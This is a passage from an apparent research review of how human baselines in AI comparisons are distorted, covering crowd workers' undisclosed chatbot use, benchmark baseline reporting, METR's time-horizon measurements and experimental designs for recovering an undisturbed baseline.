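Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made the first estimate of how much of crowd workers' writing is AI-generated. They paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, a dollar for each summary of a medical paper's abstract. To detect AI-written summaries, they trained a program on summaries of the same abstracts from before ChatGPT existed and 320 new ones generated by ChatGPT. The program was 99% accurate on examples held back from training. Of the workers' 46 new summaries,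 it classed 21 (46%) as AI-written at a cut-off of 50% probability and 15 (33%) at a cut-off of 98%. Because there were so few summaries, the confidence intervals for these two figures together span 20% to 61%.

Keystroke records supported the result. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the program classed all five as human-written. Of 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract, it classed 10 as AI-written. But the task was laborious for people and easy for chatbots, so the estimate may be too high for other kinds of work.

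*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on Prolific, estimated that 28 to 35% of summaries were written with AI when the instructions did not mention it. The study also directly asked some workers, chosen at random, not to use AI. Among the summaries that the detection program classed as human, those written after this request kept 6.2% fewer of the abstract's important keywords. The request may have made people try less hard, which would be an information effect. It may also have removed AI-written summaries that the program had missed, since AI-written summaries tended to keep more keywords.

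By 2025, suspected AI use differed greatly between Prolific and MTurk. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on both platforms, with about 50 people on each. They suspected participants of using AI if the participants copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. By that standard, 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk were suspected of using AI. Some of the MTurk accounts may not have belonged to independent people, because 41% had closely related internet addresses.

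The largest study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), drew on the chat histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. A language model checked the conversations they had during each Prolific study. Between December 2022 and February 2026, ChatGPT contributed to answers in 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1%, and the share did not rise over time. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for their answers at least once, 21 people accounted for 64% of the cases.

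The table shows how much each estimate would raise a baseline of 60%, assuming as before that the model is right 90% of the time.

| Platform and date | Task | Share with AI help | Rise in baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk, June 2023 | Summaries | 33–46% | 10–14 points |
| Prolific, July 2023 | Summaries | 28–35% | 8–11 points |
| MTurk, summer 2025 | Survey | 84% | 25 points |
| Prolific, summer 2025 | Survey | 8% | 2 points |
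| Prolific, 2022–26 | Many kinds of study | 1% | 0.3 points |

The 1% figure is the best estimate for Prolific as a whole, but it could be too low for a human baseline on a hard test. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers were more likely to use AI in longer and better-paid studies. About half of the affected submissions involved factual knowledge, comprehension or reasoning. The figure also leaves out the use of other chatbots, which most of these workers used too. On the other hand, people who use ChatGPT every week are probably more likely than other workers to use it in a study.

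Researchers may also fail to notice AI use in multiple-choice answers. In the survey *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers online reported seeing AI-written ones, and they mentioned writing style most often as the clue. Multiple-choice answers lack this clue, and about half of the affected submissions on Prolific included choices, ratings or exact answers.

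AI use doesn't always raise the human score. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice comprehension question that three leading chatbots answered correctly. Only 67% of the suspected AI users got it right, compared with 91% of the others. The suspected users may have used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading.

If AI users are less careful or less able than other workers, discarding their answers makes the baseline too high. Suppose the 30% of workers in the first example who used the model would have scored only 40% without it. The true unaided baseline would be 54%, but dropping them would give 60%.

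All these estimates measure how often workers use AI, so they are indirect evidence of how workers react to being compared with it.

### When a model can do the task for a few cents

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do the short, tedious tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work. They gave eight such tasks to 23 models, with 20 attempts per model at each task.

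| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 100% |
| Finding two numbers that sum to 10 | 97.6% |
| Decoding letters with a key | 94.1% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 90.0% |
| Reading distorted text | 77.4% |
| Copying a string of symbols | 37.0% |
| Counting zeros in a grid | 27.2% |
| Small sudoku | 25.0% |

The averages understate how well the best models can do the last three tasks. The best model for each reached 85% on counting zeros, 85% on sudoku and 75% on copying symbols. Someone who chose the best model for every task would average 93%. The newest models tested dated from March 2026, and newer versions had usually done better than older ones, so these tasks have probably become easier to hand over to AI since then.

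The two models with the best overall accuracy cost less than 25 cents for 20 attempts at a task. At a typical rate of 25 cents per correct answer, those attempts would earn a worker about $4.

Belotti and colleagues suggest checking whether workers respond as people would. Offering the models money did not affect their accuracy, and the models neither improved with practice nor got tired. Response to pay seems an unreliable test, because the Cornell robot experiments showed that some people hardly respond to it. The Cornell students did improve with practice, so checking for improvement might work better, at least for spotting people who hand the whole task to a model.

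When a task is this easy to hand over to an AI, an unsupervised worker's score may reflect access to a good model instead of skill or effort. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. A researcher testing whether an AI outperforms people needs to know that the people worked without AI, since otherwise the AI is being compared partly with other models. An employer considering replacing staff with software needs to know what the staff produce with their usual tools, which may include a chatbot. For that employer, an unaided baseline would make the software look more valuable than it is.

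### Hearing the AI's answer

Even a supervised study can expose people to an AI's answers, for example if they grade a model's work before doing the same task themselves. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tested how such exposure affects moral judgements. They randomly assigned 165 people to four groups and gave them 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. One group answered without hearing anyone else's view. People in the second group joined a video call with six others who secretly followed a script and all gave the same answer. The other two groups heard a robotic voice they believed was an AI, which gave one group only an answer and the other an answer with a short justification. In 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answer went against common moral norms.

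The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, while answers without reasons had clearly less influence. The paper does not explain its measure of conformity clearly, so the order of the groups is more informative than the size of the differences. Each group had only about 40 people, so the AI that gave reasons could have had noticeably less influence than the human majority.

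Participants answered aloud and also on a private form. In the group with the human majority, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, so people often went along with the majority in public but not in private. The figure was under 3% for both AI groups. A private answer form might therefore undo much of the effect of group pressure, but it would not help when the AI's reasons had persuaded people.

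The experiment is direct evidence that hearing an AI can change people's answers, but it does not isolate an information effect. The human majority gave no reasons, and nobody heard the AI's reasons attributed to a person, so the arguments may have mattered more than their source. People might also be harder to sway on exam questions than on moral dilemmas, because they can check some of the answers themselves.

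### Go players after AlphaGo

People who learn from an AI over several years may really become better at the task. The best evidence comes from Go, a board game in which Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. To measure the quality of each move, it used KataGo, a program that plays better than any human, to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017.

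Memorising the programs' moves could explain some of the rise in move quality, but probably not all of it. Quality also improved among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and after move 20, by which point almost every game had reached a sequence that no earlier game in the data contained. Players also replied better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.

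This is indirect evidence, and a comparison over time can't rule out other causes. However, *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

Human play has also become more like the programs'. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a steep rise since 2017 in how often professionals choose the same move as a program similar to AlphaGo's successor. But Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had only a modest and short-lived effect on the mix of openings. The findings are compatible because Beheim classified openings by their first two moves, and much could still have changed in the moves that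 followed.

Professional Go players from 2021 are therefore a tougher baseline for a new program than those from 2015. Researchers who want to know whether the program can beat today's players should compare it with the 2021 players, because what players have learned from AI is now part of their skill. To measure how far programs have advanced since 2015, researchers need a fixed baseline, such as game records from before AlphaGo. However, experience with AI does not always improve unaided performance, as the fall in unaided polyp detection in Poland suggests.

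### Rejecting good advice when others can see

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. After each choice they saw an AI's recommendation, and if it differed from their answer they could switch to it. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, and none of them was more accurate alone. A human resources specialist would score their work and influence who was invited back at double the pay. The specialist would see every worker's final accuracy and, for a randomly chosen two-thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

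Workers switched to the AI's answer on 30.5% of images when their AI use was private and on 26.2% when a specialist could see it. Their final accuracy was 79.1% when their AI use was private and 76.4% when it was visible, a drop of about 60 more errors for every 100 recommendations they stopped following. They also spent about two seconds longer on their first answers when the specialist could see their AI use, but those answers were no more accurate.

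Almog explains this with a simple model. Let p be the worker's confidence in the first answer and κ the chance that the AI is right. Someone who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever p is below κ. If each switch also harms the worker's reputation as much as a fraction λ of a wrong answer, the worker switches only when

p < κ − λ.

Ratings that workers later gave one another provide a rough value for λ. Almog showed rehired workers each other's accuracy and AI use, and paid them more if they gave high scores to people who then did well. They still deducted 0.36 points for each percentage point of AI use, while adding 1 point for each percentage point of accuracy, so λ is 0.36. A worker who believes the AI is right 85% of the time and expects that penalty would switch to its answer only when less than 49% sure of their own. Someone who is 60% sure would keep their first answer, even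 though the AI's is more likely to be right.

The workers seem to have wanted to show that they trusted their own judgement. Almog let them choose a quality to highlight in their public feedback. When they thought the feedback would also reveal their AI use, the share who chose confidence in their own judgement rose from 12% to 26%. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good record did not make them more willing to follow the AI.

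A similar effect appeared when future work was not at stake. In Almog (2025), *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, 220 people on Prolific did the same task for a bonus that depended only on answering one randomly chosen round correctly. Everyone had to join a short video call to hear the result, and half knew that the caller would also compare their AI use with the average. That half followed the AI on about 39.5% of images, compared with 44.0% for the others, and their accuracy was 78.2% rather than 80.9%. Only the non-white participants seemed to react, but the subgroups were small and the larger Upwork experiment found no such difference.

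Both experiments randomly varied who could see people's AI use while keeping the AI the same. They are good evidence about the effect of visibility, but only indirect evidence about human baselines, because nobody was competing with the AI. They matter most for uplift studies that record screens or log AI use. On Upwork, access to the AI improved accuracy over workers' first answers by 23.8 points when its use was private and by 20.3 points when it was visible. An uplift study with visible logs could therefore understate the benefit of AI by about 15%. In METR's first trial, by contrast, several developers said the experiment had led them to overuse AI. Whether observation makes people rely on AI more or less probably depends on what they think the observer wants to see.

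The same reluctance could help researchers who want unaided answers, because people may avoid chatbots if they expect someone to notice. But in the Prolific follow-up, Veselovsky and colleagues found that workers who had heard of studies tracking AI use were no less likely to use it.

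## Human baselines in AI benchmarks

Many claims that an AI outperforms people come from benchmarks, whose human scores are often based on a handful of participants. There is only indirect evidence of how much those scores shift with participants' motivation or their knowledge that they are being compared with an AI. This evidence comes from changes in pay, viewing time and the choice of participants, not from changes in what participants knew about the AI.

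### What benchmark papers report

In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used a checklist to review 115 human baselines. They concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to reliably measure differences between people and models.

*HumanVQA* audited visual benchmarks and found 49 that had a human baseline. Of these, 28 did not state how many people took part, only one gave a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. The studies may have been careful, but nobody can reconstruct them from the papers. The audit did not record what participants knew about the AI, so it can't show how often benchmark makers report that.

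*STREAM (ChemBio)* gives full credit only to developers that report how they motivated participants to do well, how long participants spent on a typical question, and any signs of poor effort. In the standard's invented example, 15 experts earn $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores, and 14 of them rate their own effort at 8 out of 10 or higher. Such a report would show that the experts tried hard, but not whether they did it for the money or to avoid losing to an AI. STREAM doesn't specifically ask what participants knew about the comparison, though a developer might report this under its request for anything else in the testing environment that may have affected performance.

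In tests of dangerous abilities, developers often treat expert-level performance as a warning sign. STREAM cautions that poorly motivated experts would make a model look more dangerous than it is. Experts who try harder because they want to beat the model would make it look less dangerous.

An AI model and the people it is compared with may not have taken the same test. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined three developers' reports from spring 2025. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no expert scores. When Reed and colleagues added published ones, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. But on a virology test, the experts had to find every correct answer, while the model had to pick only one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the easier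 format and 44% on the harder one, although the questions also differed slightly. That 15-point difference is probably much larger than any effect of rivalry with an AI.

### Participants who can guess

Participants may realize they are being compared with an AI even if the instructions don't mention it. *AffToM* (2026), a benchmark on understanding emotions in videos, used five graduate students as its human testers. They had backgrounds in computer science and multimodal learning, the field that builds models for such tasks, so they would have known without being told why their answers were wanted. Between them, they answered 222 of 250 questions correctly, or 88.8%.

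*VISTA* (2026), which tests models in interactive games, collects human scores from several other benchmarks. For one of them, GameWorld, the human players were two computer science graduate students. The organisers of another, ARC-AGI-3, recruited 486 members of the public without selecting for special skills. These recruits were probably less likely than the students to guess that their scores would be compared with an AI's, though the benchmark's name would have revealed this.

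Scores from a small group can also look more reliable than they are. In *PsycheMME* (2026), a benchmark on social understanding in videos, five annotators each answered the same 300 questions. Their scores ranged from 84.3% to 86.7% and averaged 85.3%. This narrow range suggests that chance differences between the five had little effect on the average, but if all of them tried unusually hard, their scores would be just as close together and too high.

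### The same questions under four conditions

*HumanVQA* also includes an experiment that helps show how much these worries matter. In it, 153 people answered questions about 960 images. Each person was tested under four conditions: the image appeared either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and the question came either before or after it. Accuracy was 66.9% when people saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then the question, but 81.0% when they read the question first and had unlimited time. Of 20 models, 13 beat people under the first condition and only six under the second.

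On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, the published human accuracy is 98.95%, but participants in a controlled experiment reached at most 60.6%. They could not zoom in, and some details may have been too small to see on a fixed-size display.

It makes sense to check whether participants saw the same thing as the model before asking whether they felt competitive, because even someone who tries very hard cannot read a sign that is three pixels high.

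### How METR timed its contractors

METR's time-horizon studies use people's working time as the baseline instead of their accuracy. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated a horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every 212 days since 2019.

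METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the longer tasks. They had about five years of experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. It paid bonuses for completing a task and for being faster than other contractors, so they were competing with each other whether or not they thought about the AI. METR's own staff timed themselves on the shortest tasks, which took seconds.

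The pay scheme also gave contractors a reason to abandon slow tasks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a task pays a $100 bonus and a contractor who is stuck has a 20% chance of finishing it in another four hours. Carrying on is worth $5 an hour in expected bonuses. A new task with the same bonus and a 60% chance of success in two hours is worth $30 an hour, so the contractor would expect to earn more by switching. METR accepted this because it wanted as many successful attempts as it could get for its money.

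Of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, 286 succeeded, and METR used only successful attempts to set most task lengths. It did this because measuring how people's chance of success grows with time would have required many more attempts, and because people failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of expertise in the subject. For one group of eight-hour research tasks, METR instead fixed the time and used people's average score.

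Counting only successes makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have taken longest are the most likely to give up. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and think it makes them underestimate the models. They are least confident about the lengths of the longest tasks, which matter most as models improve. Often, fewer than half of the attempts at these tasks succeeded.

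### If everyone had worked 20% faster

Write t for the time people take on a task and h for a model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues fit

p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where p is the model's chance of success, β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number into a probability. Since σ(0) is one half, the model succeeds half the time when t equals h.

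Suppose workers would have finished every task in 20% less time at full effort. Each human time t then becomes 0.8t, but the model's successes and failures stay the same. The equation gives the same probabilities only if the horizon h also falls by 20%, so a 10-hour horizon becomes 8 hours.

The growth rate stays the same. Because log(0.8h) = log h + log 0.8, every model's point on a logarithmic graph moves down by the same amount, which leaves the slope of the line through the points unchanged. The doubling time is still 212 days, but models reach each horizon about a third of a doubling, or 68 days, later.

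This result holds only if greater effort shortens every task by the same proportion. But people have much more room to speed up on a bug that takes a day than on choosing the right file in three seconds. Suppose measured horizons rise a thousandfold, from 36 seconds to 10 hours, and full effort would have reduced the 10 hours to 8 but left the 36 seconds unchanged. The corrected rise would be 800-fold, and the doubling time would be about 219 days instead of 212. That change would be hard to notice, because the published confidence interval runs from 171 to 249 days.

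More motivation could also make the recorded times longer. Imagine that three contractors would need two, four and eight hours for a task, and the slowest gives up. METR averages times using the geometric mean, which gives 2.8 hours for the two who finish. If better pay cuts all three contractors' times by 20% and persuades the slowest to finish, the average rises to 3.2 hours. The task now counts as longer, so a model that completes it looks more capable. The direction of the error therefore depends on whether motivation mainly speeds people up or stops them from quitting.

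Who does the tasks may affect a human baseline more than how hard they try. On four small jobs from METR's own code, contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If every human time differed by a factor of five, the trend would shift by about 16 months, compared with ten weeks for the 20% gain in effort. METR designed its main tasks to need little background knowledge, so the difference in times should be much smaller on those.

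### Criticism of the time-horizon baselines

In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a contributor to METR's task collection criticised the human baselines. Attempts mostly ended at around eight hours, so a task that takes people 1 to 10 hours could end up with about the same baseline time as one that takes 1 to 100, provided someone finished each. The contributor was even more suspicious of the tasks that nobody had completed, whose lengths METR had to estimate. For the contributor's own task, METR's main evidence was the hours a tester reported, and both the tester and the contributor earned more if the tester reported more hours. METR's data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

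These are serious objections to the times given for individual tasks, but they barely affect the trend. When the contributor removed every task with an estimated length, the forecast hardly changed. In a reply, one of the METR researchers was likewise surest that growth on METR's tasks was exponential, less sure of the doubling time, still less sure of the exact horizons, and least sure how far any of it applied to real software work.

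Motivation matters much more if the same contractors are used to measure what people can do. Kwa and colleagues calculated a 50% time horizon of about 1.5 hours for the contractors, although METR would pay them for up to eight hours on a task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because many of the failures seemed to result from the pay scheme.

A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, shows what can happen when a measure uses those failures. Its author proposed measuring the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's contractors. In the fitted curves, the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. Write a for the height of such a line at one minute and b for how steeply it falls. The model's line then crosses the human one at

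log t = (a_model − a_human)/(b_model − b_human).

When the two lines are almost parallel, the crossing point can be implausibly far away because the denominator is close to zero. For Claude Opus 4.5, it came to 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If well-paid people did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the crossing point would fall to 35.9 minutes.

The paper used the larger figure to argue for better human baselines, not as a literal estimate. The estimated date at which models would catch up with people moved less, from early to late 2026. The same doubt about motivation can therefore require only a minor correction to one measure but make another unusable.

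### An open contest

In 2025, the research group Epoch AI held an openly announced competition on FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. About 40 mathematics students and experts worked in eight teams, with four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. The average team solved 19%, compared with about 22% for OpenAI's o4-mini.

A team contest should get closer to people's best effort than paying strangers to work alone, but it also encourages rivalry. If the teams tried harder because they were competing with an AI, the model's lead over teams that didn't know about it would have been more than 3 points. If the time limit kept the teams from solving problems they could have solved in a day, the lead is weak evidence of a difference in ability. One problem is worth more than 4 points, so the average team was less than one problem behind the model.

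How Epoch AI combined the teams' scores affected the comparison more than a modest change in effort would have. The model beat the average team but lost to all eight teams combined, which solved about 35% of the problems when a problem counted as solved if any team solved it. Both results are correct, but they use different baselines, one a typical team and the other the combined abilities of 40 people. An individual mathematician would be a third baseline.

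### An exam that people should find easy

Rivalry with an AI can't raise human scores as much on Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues' *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of 544 questions that most people should be able to answer. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Someone who already gets 97% of such questions right can gain at most 3 percentage points by trying harder, but can lose many more by getting bored.

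The choice of questions also favours people. Each family of four questions started with one that reviewers judged easy for a person without special knowledge and that at least one of five AI models had got wrong at least once in four tries. This selection therefore explains part of any gap between people and those models, however hard the people try. Such questions are useful for finding a model's weaknesses, but are a poor sample for deciding whether it is better than people in general.

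Small lapses in attention matter more when the score depends on consistency. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the related questions in a family. A person who gets 97% of questions right and makes slips at random would also lose points under a strict rule, answering all four questions in a family correctly only 89% of the time. If greater care raised that person's accuracy to 99%, the figure would be 96%. A 2-point improvement on single questions thus becomes about 7 points on whole families, so researchers who want a human baseline for consistency need to pay particular attention to boredom and fatigue.

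### Ten cents for a correct answer

The simplest way to measure how much motivation affects a benchmark score is to give the same questions to people with and without a reward. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) came close to this in *ChatBench*. They recruited online workers to answer multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, some alone and some with a chatbot. In the main study, workers earned $5 for taking part and 10 cents for each correct answer, or up to $1.20 extra for 12 questions.

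Before the main study, Chang and colleagues ran one pilot with 100 workers and no bonus and another with 60 workers and a bonus. They published the data from both, so other researchers can compare the scores. But pilots of this size could detect only a large effect. If workers' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about ±6 points. Reliably detecting a shift of 4 points would take about 400 workers in each group.

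The pilots were also separate rounds of recruitment, so the workers may have differed in ways other than pay. Chang and colleagues left both pilots out of their main analysis to keep the participants comparable. A proper test of the bonus would randomly assign workers within one study to receive it or not.

Such a test would also need to prevent cheating, because a bonus for correct answers makes it more tempting to ask a chatbot. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in better-paid studies. If unsupervised workers scored higher with a bonus, they might have tried harder or copied more. Even without cheating, the test would measure the effect of money, which may be quite different from the effect of knowing that the opponent is an AI.

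### Claims that a few points could reverse

Since there is no good estimate of the shift, the most useful check is how large it would have to be to change the winner. Some published leads are so small that a very slight shift could reverse them. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models and 36 people on their knowledge of their own abilities, their understanding of other people and related skills. It reports that the best model, which scored 66.8, surpassed the human averages, but the 12 engineers in the study averaged 66.7. The engineers answered 153 questions in a test designed to take up to five hours, so fatigue alone could have lowered their average by more than the 0.1-point gap.

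SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, has a human baseline of 83.7% from nine people. Its makers used to state on its website that these people outperformed every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but have since crossed out that claim. If the baseline is a simple average, one person scoring about 16 points lower would have erased the lead over Claude Fable.

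| Comparison | People | Model | Shift that would erase the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, engineers and best model | 66.7 | 66.8 | 0.1 points |
| SimpleBench, nine people and Claude Fable | 83.7% | 81.9% | 1.8 points |
| FrontierMath contest, average team and o4-mini | 19% | 22% | 3 points |
| Li and colleagues, engineers and median model | 66.7 | 57.9 | 8.8 points |

A shift of 4 points, as in the examples at the start, could change the winner in the first three rows. In the last row, the winner would change only if the engineers had scored almost 9 points above their normal level.

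METR's growth rate is more reliable than any of these gaps, because an error that multiplies all human times by the same factor does not affect it. Kwa and colleagues note that even if their horizons were off by a factor of ten, the trend would still predict that in under a decade AI agents could do a large fraction of software tasks that take people days or weeks. At one doubling every 212 days, a tenfold error shifts the forecast by a little under two years. Such an error does affect claims about what a model can do today. If people working at full effort would need only 8 hours for the tasks METR rates at 10, a model with a measured 10-hour horizon would succeed less than half the time on tasks that take those people 10 hours.

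## Study designs that recover an undisturbed baseline

Small benchmark leads would be easier to trust if researchers knew what the same people would have scored without knowing about the AI. Six study designs can estimate that score or at least set limits on it. They differ mainly in who learns about the comparison and when. The evidence on how well they work is mostly indirect, because it comes largely from studies of seeds, antidepressants and economic games, not of workers compared with an AI.

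### Records from before the announcement

An employer that already records its staff's work can take the baseline from a period before anyone had heard of the comparison. These records contain no information effect, because the staff didn't yet know about the comparison. They measure typical performance, including old habits such as the output restriction in the bank wiring room. The design saves money on data collection, but it assumes that the tasks, the staff and the way of keeping records stayed the same until the test of the AI. Ordinary records often show how fast people worked but not how well.

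A before-and-after study can easily set its baseline too late, when an AI tool is already in use. *Intuition to Evidence* (Kumar, Khare and colleagues, 2025) compared 300 engineers at one company with their own earlier records. The time taken to review a proposed code change fell by 31.8% between the first six months (September 2024 to February 2025) and the next six. But the company's AI review tool had been running since September 2024, so the baseline for review times comes from months when an AI was already reviewing code. The paper calls this period "pre-deployment", which is correct only for the code-writing tool, released in March 2025. The 31.8% figure understates the review tool's full saving if the tool saved time from the start, and overstates it if the engineers' work simply became easier to review.

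Records used as a baseline for comparison with an AI should end before the first rumour of the comparison, which may come months before the official announcement. Researchers who recruit strangers have no such records, but they can test everyone at the start. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring people's performance before they learn which group they are in. Disappointment at being in the control group then can't affect the first score, though people still know they have joined a study of AI.

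### Telling only half of the participants

The most direct design gives everyone the same tasks and pay, then tells a randomly chosen half that their results will be compared with an AI's. The uninformed half's score is the undisturbed baseline, and the difference between the halves is d, the shift caused by knowing. In a game or negotiation, researchers can also vary the actual opponent separately from what participants are told about it, as Ferraz and Houf did in their auction. The design assumes that the informed half don't tell the others about the comparison and that the others don't guess. These assumptions probably wouldn't hold for graduate students who build AI models.

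The main cost is the number of people. Write δ for the shift in standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/δ²

people, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80%. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, n is about 1,570. The last column of the table uses the stricter level of 0.5% that the 2026 guidelines recommend for new claims about AI's effects.

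| Shift in standard deviations | Shift in points, if the standard deviation is 20 | People per group, 5% level | People per group, 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1,570 | 2,663 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 393 | 666 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 175 | 296 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 99 | 167 |

The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when a field has no better estimate. That may be reasonable for the benefit of using an AI, but it is too optimistic for the effect of merely hearing about one. A study with 296 people per group would have about a 6% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations at the stricter significance level.

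An earlier test reduces the number of workers needed, because researchers can adjust for how good each person already was. If scores on the two tests correlate at 0.7, each group needs only 1 − 0.7², or 51%, as many people, which is about 800 instead of 1,570. Telling whole teams at a time about the comparison with an AI helps to stop the news from spreading, but it increases the number needed. Colleagues tend to perform alike, so ten people from one team provide less information than ten strangers.

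### Stating the chance of a comparison

Researchers can avoid leaving anyone uninformed by telling everyone that a comparison may happen and varying how likely it is. The idea comes from *Selective trials* (Chassang, Padró i Miquel and Snowberg, 2012), which analyses experiments whose results depend heavily on effort that the researcher can't see. Participants in these designs can give something up to change their chance of receiving a treatment, which shows how much they expect from it.

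Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects*, proposed a simpler version for drug trials. The researcher randomly places patients in a group with a high chance of getting the drug or a group with a low chance, and tells them that chance. Within each group, a second random draw decides who gets the drug and who gets a placebo, without anyone knowing the result. Write Y(1, H) for the average result of patients who got the drug when the stated chance was high, Y(0, L) for those who got the placebo when it was low, and so on. The four averages give three effects:

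- Y(1, L) − Y(0, L) is the effect of the drug when patients have low expectations.
- Y(0, H) − Y(0, L) is the effect of expectations without the drug.
- [Y(1, H) − Y(0, H)] − [Y(1, L) − Y(0, L)] is the extra benefit of the drug when patients have high expectations.

Nobody had yet run such a trial, so Chassang and colleagues compared six existing antidepressant trials in which the chance of getting the drug ranged from 50% to 70%. Fewer patients dropped out when the chance was higher. For imipramine, higher expectations improved depression scores by 5.1 points on a 40-point scale even without the drug. For paroxetine, higher expectations had no effect on their own but added 3.4 points to the drug's benefit. The patients came from different trials and may have differed in other ways, so Chassang and colleagues call the results only suggestive.

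In a benchmark study, researchers could tell one group that there is a 10% chance they will compare its members' answers with an AI's, and tell another group that the chance is 90%. After everyone has finished, the researchers draw lots at the stated odds to decide whose answers to compare. The draw comes too late to affect scores, so only the effect of expectations remains. Suppose the first group averages 70.5% and the second 74.5%. If scores rise linearly with the stated chance, people would average 70% with no chance of a comparison and 75% if it were certain.

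Assuming a straight line is risky. If any mention of an AI provokes rivalry, both groups will score 75% and the researchers will wrongly conclude that knowledge has no effect. A third group that hears nothing about an AI would reveal the mistake, but it would again leave some people uninformed.

The full design is more useful in a game, where the AI takes part. The first random draw sets the stated chance of facing an AI, and the second decides whether the opponent really is one. The first formula then gives the opponent effect, and the second gives the information effect. The third shows whether the information effect is larger when the opponent also plays like a machine. Ferraz and Houf had to assume that it is not. Chassang and colleagues warn that estimating this difference may take more participants. According to the 2026 guidelines, such interactions require about four times the usual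 number.

### An open trial beside a blind one

In an uplift study, researchers can measure how much the control group reacts to being the control group by running the trial twice, once openly and once blind. Bulte, Beekman and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Responses and the Impact of New Agricultural Technologies*, did this with cowpea seed in Tanzania. They randomly divided 583 farming households into four groups. Two groups knew whether they had received a modern or a traditional variety. The other two received seed that looked the same, from field workers who did not know which kind it was either. These are the average harvests:

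| Seed | Farmers knew the variety | Farmers did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Modern | 9.9 kg | 9.9 kg |
| Traditional | 7.2 kg | 9.4 kg |

In the open trial, modern seed appeared to add 2.6 kg. In the blind trial it added only 0.5 kg, which could easily be due to chance. Farmers who knew they had traditional seed harvested 2.2 kg less than farmers who had the same seed without knowing it. The control group's reaction therefore accounts for about four fifths of the apparent benefit.

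The farmers may have been acting sensibly, though the result looks like resentful demoralization. Those who knew they had traditional seed planted it on smaller plots, averaging 284 square metres compared with 349 in the blind groups, and presumably kept their other land and time for crops they expected to do better. A worker in the control group of an AI trial could similarly save effort for tasks that matter more.

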